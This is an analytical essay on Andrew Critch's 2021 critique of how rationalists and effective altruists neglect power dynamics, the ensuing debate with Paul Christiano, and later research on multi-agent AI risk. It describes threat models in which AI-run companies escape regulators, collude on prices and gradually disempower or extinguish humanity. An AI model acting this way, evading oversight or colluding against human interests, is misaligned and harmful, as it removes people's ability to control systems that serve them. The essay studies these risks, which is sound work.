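# Andrew Critch's 2021 critique of how rationalists and effective altruists think about power

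## What Critch argued in June 2021

On 1 June 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch posted an essay, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, on the web forum LessWrong. He addressed it to the rationality community and the effective altruism (EA) movement, which overlap. The rationality community consists of people around LessWrong who try to reason better and have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of them work on the same risks. Critch argued that both groups had become biased against thinking about power in general, and about a future in which many AI systems serve many parties with different aims.

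Critch wrote as an insider. While finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, he helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study the danger that highly capable AI might pose to humanity. He then moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

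The essay's central distinction comes from Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The report describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and classifies each case by the number of humans, then the number of systems. In the single/single case, one person or one well-unified institution delegates to one AI system. In the multi/multi case, many people or institutions delegate to many systems. Most work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, had dealt with the single/single case, as had much of the technical work on catastrophic risk.

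Critch and Krueger doubted that a single/single world would last. Once one team can get a powerful system to do what it wants, outsiders have a strong motive to seek some control over it, and the team's own members may disagree about how to use it. The makers can earn money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. They left open whether existing institutions would cope. They took hope from the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, but they also cited as a warning the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from competing firms' trading algorithms. They advised working on multi/multi problems before society needs the answers.

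### The production web

In March 2021, Critch illustrated this worry with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In a multipolar world, several actors or AI systems hold comparable power, rather than one dominating as in a unipolar world.

In Critch's "production web" scenario, technology companies begin to sell software that does a manager's job. It analyses a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Firms that decline to use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, start to trade mainly with each other. Robotic manufacturers join them, and eventually the group needs nothing from other firms. Within a few years most of the companies in the group have no human workers.

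People benefit at first. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Each company aims at something like maximum production in its sector, but its true objective is encoded in a large network of trained parameters that nobody can read. By the time people are sure that these objectives conflict with their own survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, dwindle until humans die out.

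Nobody in the story chooses that ending, and no single system causes it. Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, or with the banks automating themselves instead of losing the business, and it ends the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which company takes which step. Competitive pressure to produce keeps it going, so aligning or shutting down one company's system would not be enough. Critch wants measures that reduce this pressure, as well as AI systems that have strong preferences against pushing humans aside.

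A story of this kind can show that a disaster scenario is coherent, but not how probable it is. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said the most likely source of existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) was the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners.

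### Why Critch blamed bias

Critch opened the June essay by saying he was disappointed at how much harder it had been to interest LessWrong's readers in multi/multi questions than AI researchers who had moral concerns about their work but no close ties to the rationalist or effective altruist communities. He proposed that these communities had become "systematically biased to ignore" the topic. More than one LessWrong reader had privately given him a more flattering explanation, that the communities reason with unusual care, so a topic they pass over is probably unimportant, and the researchers who care about it are following an academic fashion.

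Critch says this observation comes from his own experience. It also has a possible innocent explanation. People who already have a detailed theory of how AI might kill everyone have more to weigh against a new theory than people who have none, so they will be harder to persuade even if they listen fairly.

At least one such listener had already answered Critch in public. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in 2020, Critch had scored fields of research by how much they help to prevent extinction. He gave 1 out of 10 to teaching AI systems people's preferences, because companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, and 8 to work on holding AI systems and their makers accountable. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, reviewed the argument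 that December in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He liked the post but rejected its ranking of the risks. Shah wrote that if he and Critch agreed about companies' incentives, they differed mainly over whether governance would cope by default, and that he was much more optimistic that it would. Shah disagreed on the merits, so bias need not explain every refusal, though it may still affect the average reader.

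### Silence and suspicion

Critch marks each part of the essay with an "epistemic status", a LessWrong custom for telling readers what kind of support a claim has. The first cause he proposes is deliberate silence, which he bases on "somewhat-publicly verifiable facts/trends". For a time, he writes, influential people in the rationality community deliberately avoided multi/multi questions. They feared that discussing competition over AI would encourage it, because companies and governments that began to worry about whose values a powerful AI would serve might go to war over the answer, ideologically or physically. They had some reason to think their discussions mattered, since the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known, accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI. Critch admits that he sometimes kept quiet for the same reason.

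His main example is a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote much of LessWrong's early material. Yudkowsky made the remark in a semi-private group and let Critch publish it. He recalled a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" in the years before Elon Musk took an interest in AI. It was "a fragile equilibrium", he wrote, and he had to fight for it whenever "some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's early name for AI that is good for humanity.) He partly blamed Musk for destroying it, but allowed that it may never have had a chance of lasting.

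Critch argued that it was too late for silence on a web forum to help. It would not merge OpenAI with DeepMind or undo the American and Chinese governments' statements about the importance of AI.

Two people's testimony about their own motives is decent evidence that the silence was real, but it doesn't show how many others took part. Yudkowsky's remark also doesn't quite fit the charge, because he was deflecting the question of whose side an AI would be on. A researcher could refuse that question and still study how several AI systems might bargain or fight, a distinction that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pressed in the comments. "Bias" is also a slightly odd name for this cause, since people who stay silent for a reason are exercising judgement. Critch thought that by 2021 the reason had gone and the communities were staying silent out of habit, which would make it a bias.

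Critch labels the next cause "personal experience, probably experienced by many other readers". Between about 2010 and 2013, he was trying to tell fellow graduate students that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They kept asking whose values a safe AI would serve, or who would get to decide how safe it should be. These are fair questions, but asking them almost always changed the subject, and nobody went on to ask how parties with different interests might avert extinction together. Critch built up a resistance to people who raised them. By 2015 he had begun to think that the number of parties mattered to extinction risk itself, even at a technical level. When he said so to others who worried about AI, they seemed to him to react as he once had.

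Critch's account is partly self-critical, which makes it believable as autobiography. His "probably" is harder to support, because he infers what happens in other people from its resemblance to what once happened in him. Someone who had listened to the whole multi/multi argument and found it weak might look much the same to him.

### The essay on politics

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* opens with the claim that people "go funny in the head when talking about politics". He attributes this to evolution, because being on the wrong side of an argument could get one of our ancestors killed. He says people therefore treat arguments as soldiers and support every one on their own side.

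Yudkowsky draws only narrow advice from this. Writers making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, and if the point is itself political, they can use Louis XVI as an example. His example of what to avoid is a stock puzzle from AI research, which asks whether Nixon is a pacifist, given that all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. Yudkowsky saw no reason to choose Nixon except to take a dig at Republicans. He also calls politics an important domain for each person to reason about, and denies wanting anyone to be apolitical.

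Critch quotes that denial and accepts it. Under the label "observation + speculation", he criticizes what readers did with the essay. Someone who doubts their own ability to keep a clear head may stay away from politics. People who stay away get no practice, so they never form the habits needed for clear political discussion. Critch notes that an earlier LessWrong post had already raised this worry. A forum where avoiding politics is normal will then select for people who dislike politics or find it difficult. To show the essay's reach, he counts 32 LessWrong posts that cite it and have at least 32 karma, the forum's tally of readers' votes.

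The count is sound. The list of citing posts beneath the essay now includes 37 that are older than Critch's and have scores of 32 or more, and scores tend to rise over time. But a citation count measures how well known a piece is, not how it affects readers. Some of the 37 are Yudkowsky's own articles from 2007, and others disagree with the essay, including one from 2012 whose title calls the slogan itself the mind-killer. Showing an effect would take different evidence, such as a comparison of how people reason about power before and after they absorb the norm.

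Critch adds more personal experience. At least five people he respects in the community had told him they find it hard to think about topics on which friends or co-workers disagree with them. Five is not many, and Critch does not report that any of them attributed the difficulty to Yudkowsky. People in any profession might also say the same.

Critch also knew the case for caution. He and Krueger had listed politicisation among the things that could ruin discussion of extinction risk from AI, citing climate change, where people's beliefs now follow their party. A community that keeps its distance from politics may therefore benefit from doing so, even if it loses some skill.

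### MIRI's framing and the demand for solutions

Another cause is the research programme at MIRI, Critch's former employer. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein grouped MIRI's technical problems under reliable agent designs, error-tolerant agent designs and value learning, with no heading for several AI systems or several owners. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, described the aim as creating "an AI agent" that reliably pursues its goals. Critch lists this focus on a single agent among "publicly verifiable facts" and does not call it a mistake. Mathematicians learn to start with the simplest nontrivial case, such as one agent with one principal (the person or body it acts for).

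Critch makes his criticism in the next paragraph, which he labels "speculation". He suggests that MIRI's friends and fans kept defending the single-agent picture because they were defending MIRI. In 2015, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng was comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In Critch's account, such dismissals made it more urgent to argue that powerful AI might not want what people want than to argue that people will disagree about how to use it and will need institutions that can handle the disagreement.

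The mechanism is plausible, but Critch cites no exchange in which it happened. Of all the causes, it would have been the easiest to document, since so much of the arguing took place on forums with public archives. The rule of starting with the simplest case may also be a sufficient explanation, because people who have not yet solved the one-system problem have an ordinary reason to keep working on it.

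The last cause, labelled "personal experience / reflections", is that many people ignore a problem until a solution looks plausible, and eventually come to believe that the problem does not exist. Critch had watched this happen to MIRI for years. People asked what a solution to alignment would look like, and when they got no answer, they decided that the problem was not real. He thought that the problem of building AI for cooperation instead of conflict had reached the same stage. In the March post, he had already complained about critics who could not make sense of a danger until he offered a solution.

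This explanation doesn't account for the communities' neglect. Critch set out to explain a difference between LessWrong's readers and other AI researchers, and both groups share this habit. If anything, the communities should be less prone to it than most, since they have spent years on alignment without a solution in sight.

### Counter-influences and a modest conclusion

Critch also credited MIRI's circle with work that countered this tendency. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) deals with societies that get stuck in bad arrangements no one can fix alone. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015, let idealised agents reason about other agents that are reasoning about them. Critch regretted that the work on reflective oracles was probably too technical to affect the wider discussion.

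Critch put more hope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes a field of research into how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It names four things that cooperation depends on, which are understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and institutions. One example is a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car would make room, but only if the first can commit to moving on instead of staying in the second car's lane. The paper also warns that a group that cooperates better can use that skill to shut others out, and that some of the abilities involved are close to the ability to coerce. Critch valued the paper for dividing the subject into well-defined problems, which people who start by asking for a solution find missing.

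The paper fits poorly with Critch's thesis, though, because some of the best work on the subject was coming from inside the community he accused of neglecting it. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind, but Allan Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism.

Critch's conclusion is milder than his opening. He asks readers to consider the possibility that years of defending AI risk as a legitimate concern have left a filter bubble, and to think about what weaknesses it would likely have. He believes that a blind spot had formed around the technical side of multi/multi interaction, and that it might be starting to clear since the work of Dafoe and colleagues. He says only that aversion to politics may be weakening the communities' ability to understand the political world and agree about it.

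Critch names few actual mistakes. He doesn't cite, for example, a forecast that failed because it left out rivalry between companies, or a chance to influence policy that nobody noticed. The closest example in the essay is the loss of common purpose, which Yudkowsky mourned and blamed on Musk. One commenter asked what, concretely, the community had lost by trusting *Politics is the Mind-Killer* too much.

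Examples would have helped, because the five causes can explain how bias might have led to the neglect but can't show that the neglect was a mistake. To judge that, readers have to return to the multiplicity thesis and the production web and decide whether multi/multi problems are as dangerous as Critch believes. He said in the comments that he was more confident that the weakness existed than he was in any particular explanation for it. The weakness therefore needs separate evidence, and most of the evidence in the essay is Critch's own experience of trying to persuade people.

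## The dispute with Paul Christiano and the other comments

Christiano's first comment under *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* objected that Critch was treating two activities as one. The first is studying how AI systems that represent different parties might bargain, and what losses competition between them might cause. The second is choosing what to do based on how it would affect the balance of power. Christiano thought the rationality and effective altruism communities did a lot of work on bargaining and paid little attention to shifting power, and he defended that choice.

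### A rough count of research

To support the claim about bargaining, Christiano estimated that less than 2% of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with several AI systems interacting. He guessed that the figure for the two communities was 10–20%, and he would have been surprised if any way of dividing up their work put it below 10%. He counted game theory among AIs, alignment schemes with several principals, methods of reaching agreements, and designs that let one organisation assure another about its AI. He added that the communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment. He said they did all this even though many of them expected an unusually unipolar world, a belief he mostly rejected.

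NeurIPS (2020) accepted 1,898 papers, so 2% would be about 38. Christiano looked only at the main proceedings. These leave out papers from NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* workshop, which invited work on negotiation, trust and commitment. Multi-agent research also has its own annual conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. The computer science bibliography dblp lists many papers from its 2020 meeting in *19th AAMAS 2020* (2020). AI researchers as a whole may therefore produce far more work on multi-agent questions than the two communities do.

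Christiano was comparing shares, though, and a specialist conference and a workshop would have to be very large to raise the whole field's share from 2% to 10%. The bigger weakness is that he compares a share of accepted papers with an impression of what a loosely bounded group discusses and writes about. His ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is a guess.

The ranking is also consistent with Critch's report that LessWrong's readers were hard to persuade. People who already devote 15% of their effort to a subject may well resist devoting more because they think that share is about right.

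Christiano agreed that the communities did less than others to shift power, and said that in his own case this was "an explicit decision". He preferred work that benefits everybody, above all work that reduces the chance that AI leads to an outcome nobody wants. He knew this view was somewhat unpopular among AI researchers with moral concerns. He also said that most people in alignment readily agree that rivalry between parties could cause a catastrophe, but they resist when the person asking who should be in charge is "apparently eager to get started on the fighting".

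### Critch's higher standard

Critch agreed that the communities were "clearly over-performing" mainstream AI researchers at thinking about the future, but he was comparing the communities with the forces that will actually shape it. He thought the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power were driving those forces. Compared with those people, he said, the communities were weak at thinking about both bargaining and the balance of power, so his thesis did not depend on separating the two. He also had the impression that the communities mostly disdained such skills.

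Critch opens the post by comparing how readily two groups of listeners take an interest in multi/multi questions. In the reply, he instead compares one group's skill with that of the world's most influential people. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, since a person can be easy to interest in power but bad at handling it, or the reverse.

The new standard is also very hard to meet. Critch said his concern was with "the average lesswrong reader" or the average researcher interested in alignment, and he exempted Christiano by name. The average member of almost any group will be worse at politics than the people who have risen to the top of it, so the gap can be explained without a special cause such as an essay from 2007 or a habit of silence. It could still matter, because people who hope to influence what governments and companies do with AI will be dealing with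 such skilled politicians. But then the useful comparison is between those politicians and the people whom the communities send to deal with them, and Critch offered no evidence about the people they send.

### Fear of manipulation

Critch also offered a new explanation of the weakness. He divided the subject into three steps: thinking about how power works in the world, thinking about which actions would be best given that, and taking those actions, some of which shift power. He suggested that many people fear being manipulated and experience the third step as manipulation, so they react with fear or disgust and avoid it. He thought this avoidance then spreads to the first two steps, which involve only thinking.

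He then set this out as a small causal model. Fear of manipulation makes people more committed to careful reasoning, which he considered healthy. That commitment makes them better at thinking about power, and he thought this was probably why the communities were ahead of mainstream AI researchers. In some people, though, the same fear leads them to avoid the topic, and they get worse at thinking about it. Together these effects make it easy for people to form a filter bubble in which they ignore power among and around AI systems and count on single/single alignment to save the world.

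In the model, fear of manipulation both raises and lowers skill at thinking about power, so the overall effect depends on the sizes of the two effects, which Critch did not estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skill runs from 0 to 100 and that the average reader would score 50 without the fear. Fear strengthens everyone's commitment to careful reasoning, which raises their skill by 5 points, but it also leads some readers to avoid the topic, which lowers their skill by 20 points. If one reader in ten avoids the topic, the average loss is 2 points and the average score rises to 53. If four in ten do, the average loss is 8 points and the average score falls to 47. The effects cancel when a quarter of readers avoid the topic.

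So the model by itself does not show that fear has made the communities worse at thinking about power, or explain a gap between them and the elite. If skilled politicians score 80 on this invented scale, readers fall short at both 53 and 47, and most of the shortfall existed before fear had any effect. Critch lists disdain for skilled people as a variable, but none of the effects he describes involves it.

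The model is more useful as a basis for advice. Critch wanted people to stay committed to careful reasoning but become less easily alarmed by manipulation, so that fewer of them avoid the subject. With the invented numbers, ending avoidance would bring the average to 55 in either case. The advice is therefore sound if any substantial number of people avoid the topic out of fear, whatever the direction of the net effect. Critch did not want the correction to come at the expense of alignment research, and he encouraged other readers to work for Christiano at the Alignment Research Center.

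### Christiano's X and Y

Christiano replied by defining his two activities more carefully. X is thinking about how conflict works and how it affects people's ability to get things they all want. Y is thinking about how actions shift the balance of power and how people should try to shift it. Both include setting priorities on that basis. Christiano was sympathetic to both, but thought an altruist would do more good by adding to X. He said that the alignment community does a lot of X and traditionally avoids Y, and that Critch had mostly explained why people might avoid Y.

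He went through Critch's evidence to show this. The skilled people Critch held up as a standard are people who shift power. *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is mostly about taking part in politics, and LessWrong users bring it up when somebody starts to do that. Fear of manipulation could plausibly put people off a struggle over power, but it is "kind of a stretch" as a reason to avoid studying one. Critch's acquaintances who found it hard to think about topics their friends disagreed on would have the most trouble with who should hold power, because that is where people disagree. Yudkowsky's complaint was about Musk acting to change which group would get power. The work Critch praised as a corrective, such as *Inadequate Equilibria*, analyses conflict, which suggests that the communities were not short of analysis.

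Christiano allowed that people who dislike doing politics may also come to dislike talking about it, but said that Critch had not shown this happening. Critch's account of avoidance spreading from action to thought is an attempt to supply that step, but he offered no evidence for it. Some testimony comes from *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a LessWrong post from early 2021 that repeats Yudkowsky's essay under a new title because many people had remembered only the slogan. Some of them took it to mean that politics was bad, and LessWrong "ended up having a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". The site's moderators allowed political posts but kept them off the front page, except for one author's weekly pandemic updates. This supports Critch's view that the essay had effects its author did not intend, but doesn't show that those effects extended to technical questions about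 many AI systems.

Christiano's objection applies to much of the post, but he did not address some of the evidence about X. The best example is the deliberate silence about competition over AI, since discussing competition involves analysing conflict. However, that silence was mostly in the years before Musk took an interest. MIRI's focus on a single agent and people's demand for solutions are also relevant to X, but they are weaker evidence of bias.

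Christiano's distinction also fits some research poorly. A scholar might study who would gain power from advanced AI without wanting to help any of them. This falls partly under Christiano's Y, because it involves thinking about how actions shift the balance of power, but it is not "politics", his summary of most of Y. It belongs to Critch's first step, thinking about how power works. Christiano's distinction between shared problems and contests that somebody must lose does not capture Critch's distinction between thought and action. If the communities had neglected this kind of study, Critch would have a fair complaint that Christiano's defence of win-win work does not address.

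Christiano wanted the line drawn for a practical reason. He wrote that conversations about alignment outside the alignment community come under heavy social pressure to become conversations about who should have power. In his experience, Y derailed such conversations perhaps ten times as often as X did, and researchers in universities and companies were finding the pressure harder to resist. He was happy for plenty of people to work on Y, but he wanted "get better at alignment" to remain a separate project that might need a lot of investment. He thought the important division often put alignment and X on one side and Y on the other. He received two short replies thanking him for the clarification.

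### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Another commenter proposed a deeper cause, using terms from Scott Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), an essay on a blog that many rationalists read. In Alexander's description, mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, in which the state is ill and well-meaning people disagree about the cure. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with opposed interests. If someone says a higher minimum wage might hurt the poor, a mistake theorist wants to see more studies, while a conflict theorist suspects that person of working for the rich.

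The commenter thought that the two communities leaned strongly towards mistake theory, and that both mistake theory and conflict theory can serve as emotional defences. In this view, mistake theorists don't want to face that some people cannot be reasoned with, while conflict theorists don't want to face that people who hurt them often have understandable reasons and are hurting too. If that is right, mistake theorists will be biased against believing that power matters, because that would mean some disputes have to end in a fight however much everyone talks.

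The idea is interesting, but the commenter offered it only as a hypothesis, and it is hard to test. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander wrote that he had deliberately exaggerated both theories and that everyone combines them to some degree. People can also lean one way because of an argument. His later essay *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* cites the dispute over vaccines, where huge numbers of people hold sincere beliefs and few of them would gain personally if either side won.

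One reply to the comment raised a more direct difficulty. The standard warning about AI on LessWrong is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that pursues a trivial goal with overwhelming ability and destroys humanity in the process. The story involves an enormous imbalance of power, so the people who tell it can hardly be averse to the whole idea of such imbalances. But this one is between a machine and humanity, and someone could think about it every day and still prefer not to think about rivalry between people.

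### The word "power"

One reader found the argument decent but thought the phrase "power dynamics" would make people dismiss it, with some justification. The reader saw "power" as a summary statistic that may help predict who gets their way but doesn't explain how. They suggested "bargaining dynamics" instead, because bargaining has parts that can be modelled.

One commenter replied that such models do not explain power very well, because power is partly recursive. A has power because B will do what A wants, but B's willingness depends on how much power B thinks A has. Because people adjust to one another in this way, a belief alone can have real effects, as when a rumour starts a stampede. The response was that game theory can explain this if one goes beyond the introductory course, particularly to the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining.

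Both have a point. If each soldier in a coup wants to be on the side that the others join, game theory explains why they might all obey their general, why they might all desert, and why a small signal could decide the outcome, but it often can't predict which will happen.

The proposed term would also narrow the subject. A later LessWrong essay, *Three Notions of "Power"*, describes the fifteenth-century Chinese emperor Zhu Di, who received gifts and displays of submission from foreign envoys and often gave them more valuable gifts in return. He had great authority but, judging by these exchanges, little bargaining power. Kevin Systrom, by contrast, had only 13 employees at Instagram when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Renaming Critch's topic "bargaining" would cover Systrom's kind of power but exclude the emperor's. It would also turn the post into a call for more X, which Christiano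 thought the communities already did well.

### Explanations without bias

Several commenters thought ordinary reasons were enough to explain the neglect. One argued that nearly all research avoids multi/multi problems because they are harder. The commenter's example was that game theorists write more about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, than about the Stag Hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The example is poor because both games have two players in their standard form. The general point is reasonable, but it can't explain the difference Critch reported, since multi/multi problems are just as hard for AI researchers outside the communities.

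The same commenter suggested that this might be because LessWrong has many lay readers, who may hold more firmly to the rule of starting with the simplest case. They shared Critch's impression of a bias against politics, but pointed out that posts about voting theory are openly political and popular on the site, so readers who enjoy those ought to be able to tolerate multi/multi questions.

Specialisation could also account for some of Critch's trouble, because people already committed to alignment are harder to recruit. One reader accepted that power matters but had chosen to work on aligning a single system and leave the rest to others, such as the governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another thought that aligning a system and managing its use in a competitive world were both necessary for a good future, and that neither was close to being solved. This reader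 worked on alignment because "I have nothing intelligent to say" about the other problem, and did not share Critch's confidence that companies would solve single/single alignment for commercial reasons. These decisions are sensible for individuals, but if too many people make them, multi/multi work will be short of researchers even when nobody is biased.

Other readers disagreed with Critch about the problem itself. One was excited about research on cooperation but thought only a detailed comparison could show whether it did more good than alignment research. This reader also denied that a general aversion to politics explained the disagreement. Another held that the outcome would still depend on whether the first project to build superhuman AI made it safe. A third doubted that rivalry between countries would matter once such AI existed, because leaders would stop caring about their countries,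 much as people would forget their disputes if aliens arrived. That seems optimistic, since leaders would have the most reason to compete while the outcome was still undecided.

One commenter mentioned Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. One aim of the proposal was to avoid giving people "a motive" to "fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the process the AI starts with. This is an early case of a leading rationalist analysing conflict and trying to prevent it through design, and it supports Christiano's account of what the community did and did not avoid.

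### Too lenient, or too abstract

Critch also drew criticism for being too lenient with the communities. He had written that competition over AI was perhaps bound to emerge anyway. One commenter replied that this had been "blindingly obvious in 1995" and that trying to ignore it was bound to lead to dangerous mistakes. But by Critch's account, the people who kept quiet about competition had not overlooked it. The criticism would hold if their silence had led them into bad decisions, but the commenter gave no examples of any.

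The commenter who asked how *Politics is the Mind-Killer* had harmed the community also asked what a reader who agreed with Critch should do. The closest answer in Critch's exchange with Christiano is that people should make room for thinking and writing about power where many parties have a stake in AI. That is a request for a better atmosphere, which gives a willing reader little to act on.

A more useful suggestion came from someone who had searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures". These are steps by which rivals reassure each other before a crisis, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed similar measures for military AI, including clear markings on autonomous craft, areas where states agree not to send them, and rules to keep them from accidentally escalating a conflict. The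 search found five mentions. Two were the commenter's own, from 2011 and 2017, two were incidental, and the fifth was the *Alignment Newsletter*'s summary of Horowitz and Scharre's paper.

A search for one phrase will miss discussions that use other words, so five hits don't prove that the community neglected confidence-building measures. Still, studying them is a clear case of analysing conflict for everyone's benefit, which Christiano said the community did unusually often. The result suggests that its work on X focused more on game theory and the design of AI systems than on the methods that diplomats and armed forces already use.

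## Research on multi-agent risk and concentrated power since 2021

Researchers have since taken up most of what Critch said the two communities were neglecting. Some study how AI systems interact, others study how people might slowly lose influence over society, and a smaller number study how a few people could use AI to take control. But work on concentrated power often deals with a single winner, so it doesn't always concern the multi/multi case.

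### AI systems that interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong when AI systems interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, published the report. Its authors list affiliations with 30 institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Oxford, and three of the authors had also worked on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

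The report sorts failures by the systems' goals. Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but fail to work together. In a conflict, systems with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. War usually fits this definition, because both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same settlement without fighting. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, for example when rival firms' pricing programs keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues cite a case from Germany's retail petrol market.

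The researchers tested miscoordination themselves by training one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. Teaching the models opposite habits made failures almost inevitable, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real roads. But each model was following its own rule correctly, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

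Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable systems are also better at pursuing goals that clash with what other people want. They cite ARCHES, Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, for the point that aligning each system with its own user won't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. That point was the core of Critch's technical case, and by 2025 a large group of specialists was using it as a starting point.

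The report also lists seven conditions that make failures more likely:

- Systems have private information, which can make it worthwhile to bluff.
- Small errors spread through a network.
- Competition or training selects for undesirable behaviour.
- Systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops, as in the 2010 flash crash.
- Systems cannot make promises that others believe.
- A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
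- Attackers find new openings.

Hammond and colleagues describe the risks as "systematically underappreciated and understudied", which sounds a lot like Critch, but they explain the neglect differently. They write that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare and that researchers had not yet solved the problems of single agents. Both reasons would have applied even more strongly in 2021, and neither involves bias. But Hammond and colleagues offer these reasons only as part of the explanation, and they did not investigate whether bias also played a role. A foundation that promotes a field also has some motive to call it neglected.

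### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems. David Krueger, one of its co-authors, also wrote ARCHES with Critch.

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they put more weight on these systems' dependence on human work. Payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments depend on taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to keep people prosperous or to listen to them.

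The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* begins much like Critch's production web. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, so automation spreads even if many people dislike it. The change is then hard to see because people may be richer than before, even as their share of economic influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage relative disempowerment. Both scenarios end with machines using up resources that people need to survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, this can happen when AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

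The two scenarios differ in their middle stages. In Critch's, companies escape control by trading mainly with each other and pursuing objectives that nobody can interpret. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a closed group of companies, and each AI system may be doing what its owner asked. People lose their wages first, and with them much of their ability to influence companies and the state.

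Critch's production web story doesn't make it very clear why governments fail to step in. He mentions missing financial records and antitrust policy that looks only at harm to consumers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the government's own incentives change. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need of educated, productive citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their people. The comparison has limits, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But Norway still needed human officials and soldiers, and a heavily automated state might not.

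*Gradual Disempowerment* also covers culture, which plays little part in Critch's story. Harmful ideologies have so far depended on human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human help. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires AI systems to sustain a culture largely among themselves.

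Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version of Critch's production web, from a 2023 paper he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and say that it "matches ours". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. This line of research is therefore close to what Critch wanted people to study.

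The best objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. They start with the votes, the property and the armies, and if alignment works, they will also have AI advisers that can warn them. Because the process is gradual, they should have time to act.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that losing influence in one area makes it harder to use influence in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Some remedies also create a new dependence. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, people have an income, but the state gains economic leverage over them and no longer needs their taxes. A country that holds back to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't.

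This reply shows how coordination could fail, but not how likely that is. Their own example of the tobacco industry supports both sides. The industry used its money to influence governments and public attitudes for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. They could do so because voters and officials still had power when the harm became obvious. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would recognise the danger while they could still act.

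*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to a different weakness in gradual scenarios, their assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. This assumption is easy to overlook because the scenarios seem modest, requiring no sudden leap in AI's abilities. But progress would have to continue until machines could replace people in almost every role, through years in which millions of people might be losing their jobs and voting angrily.

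### A few people in control

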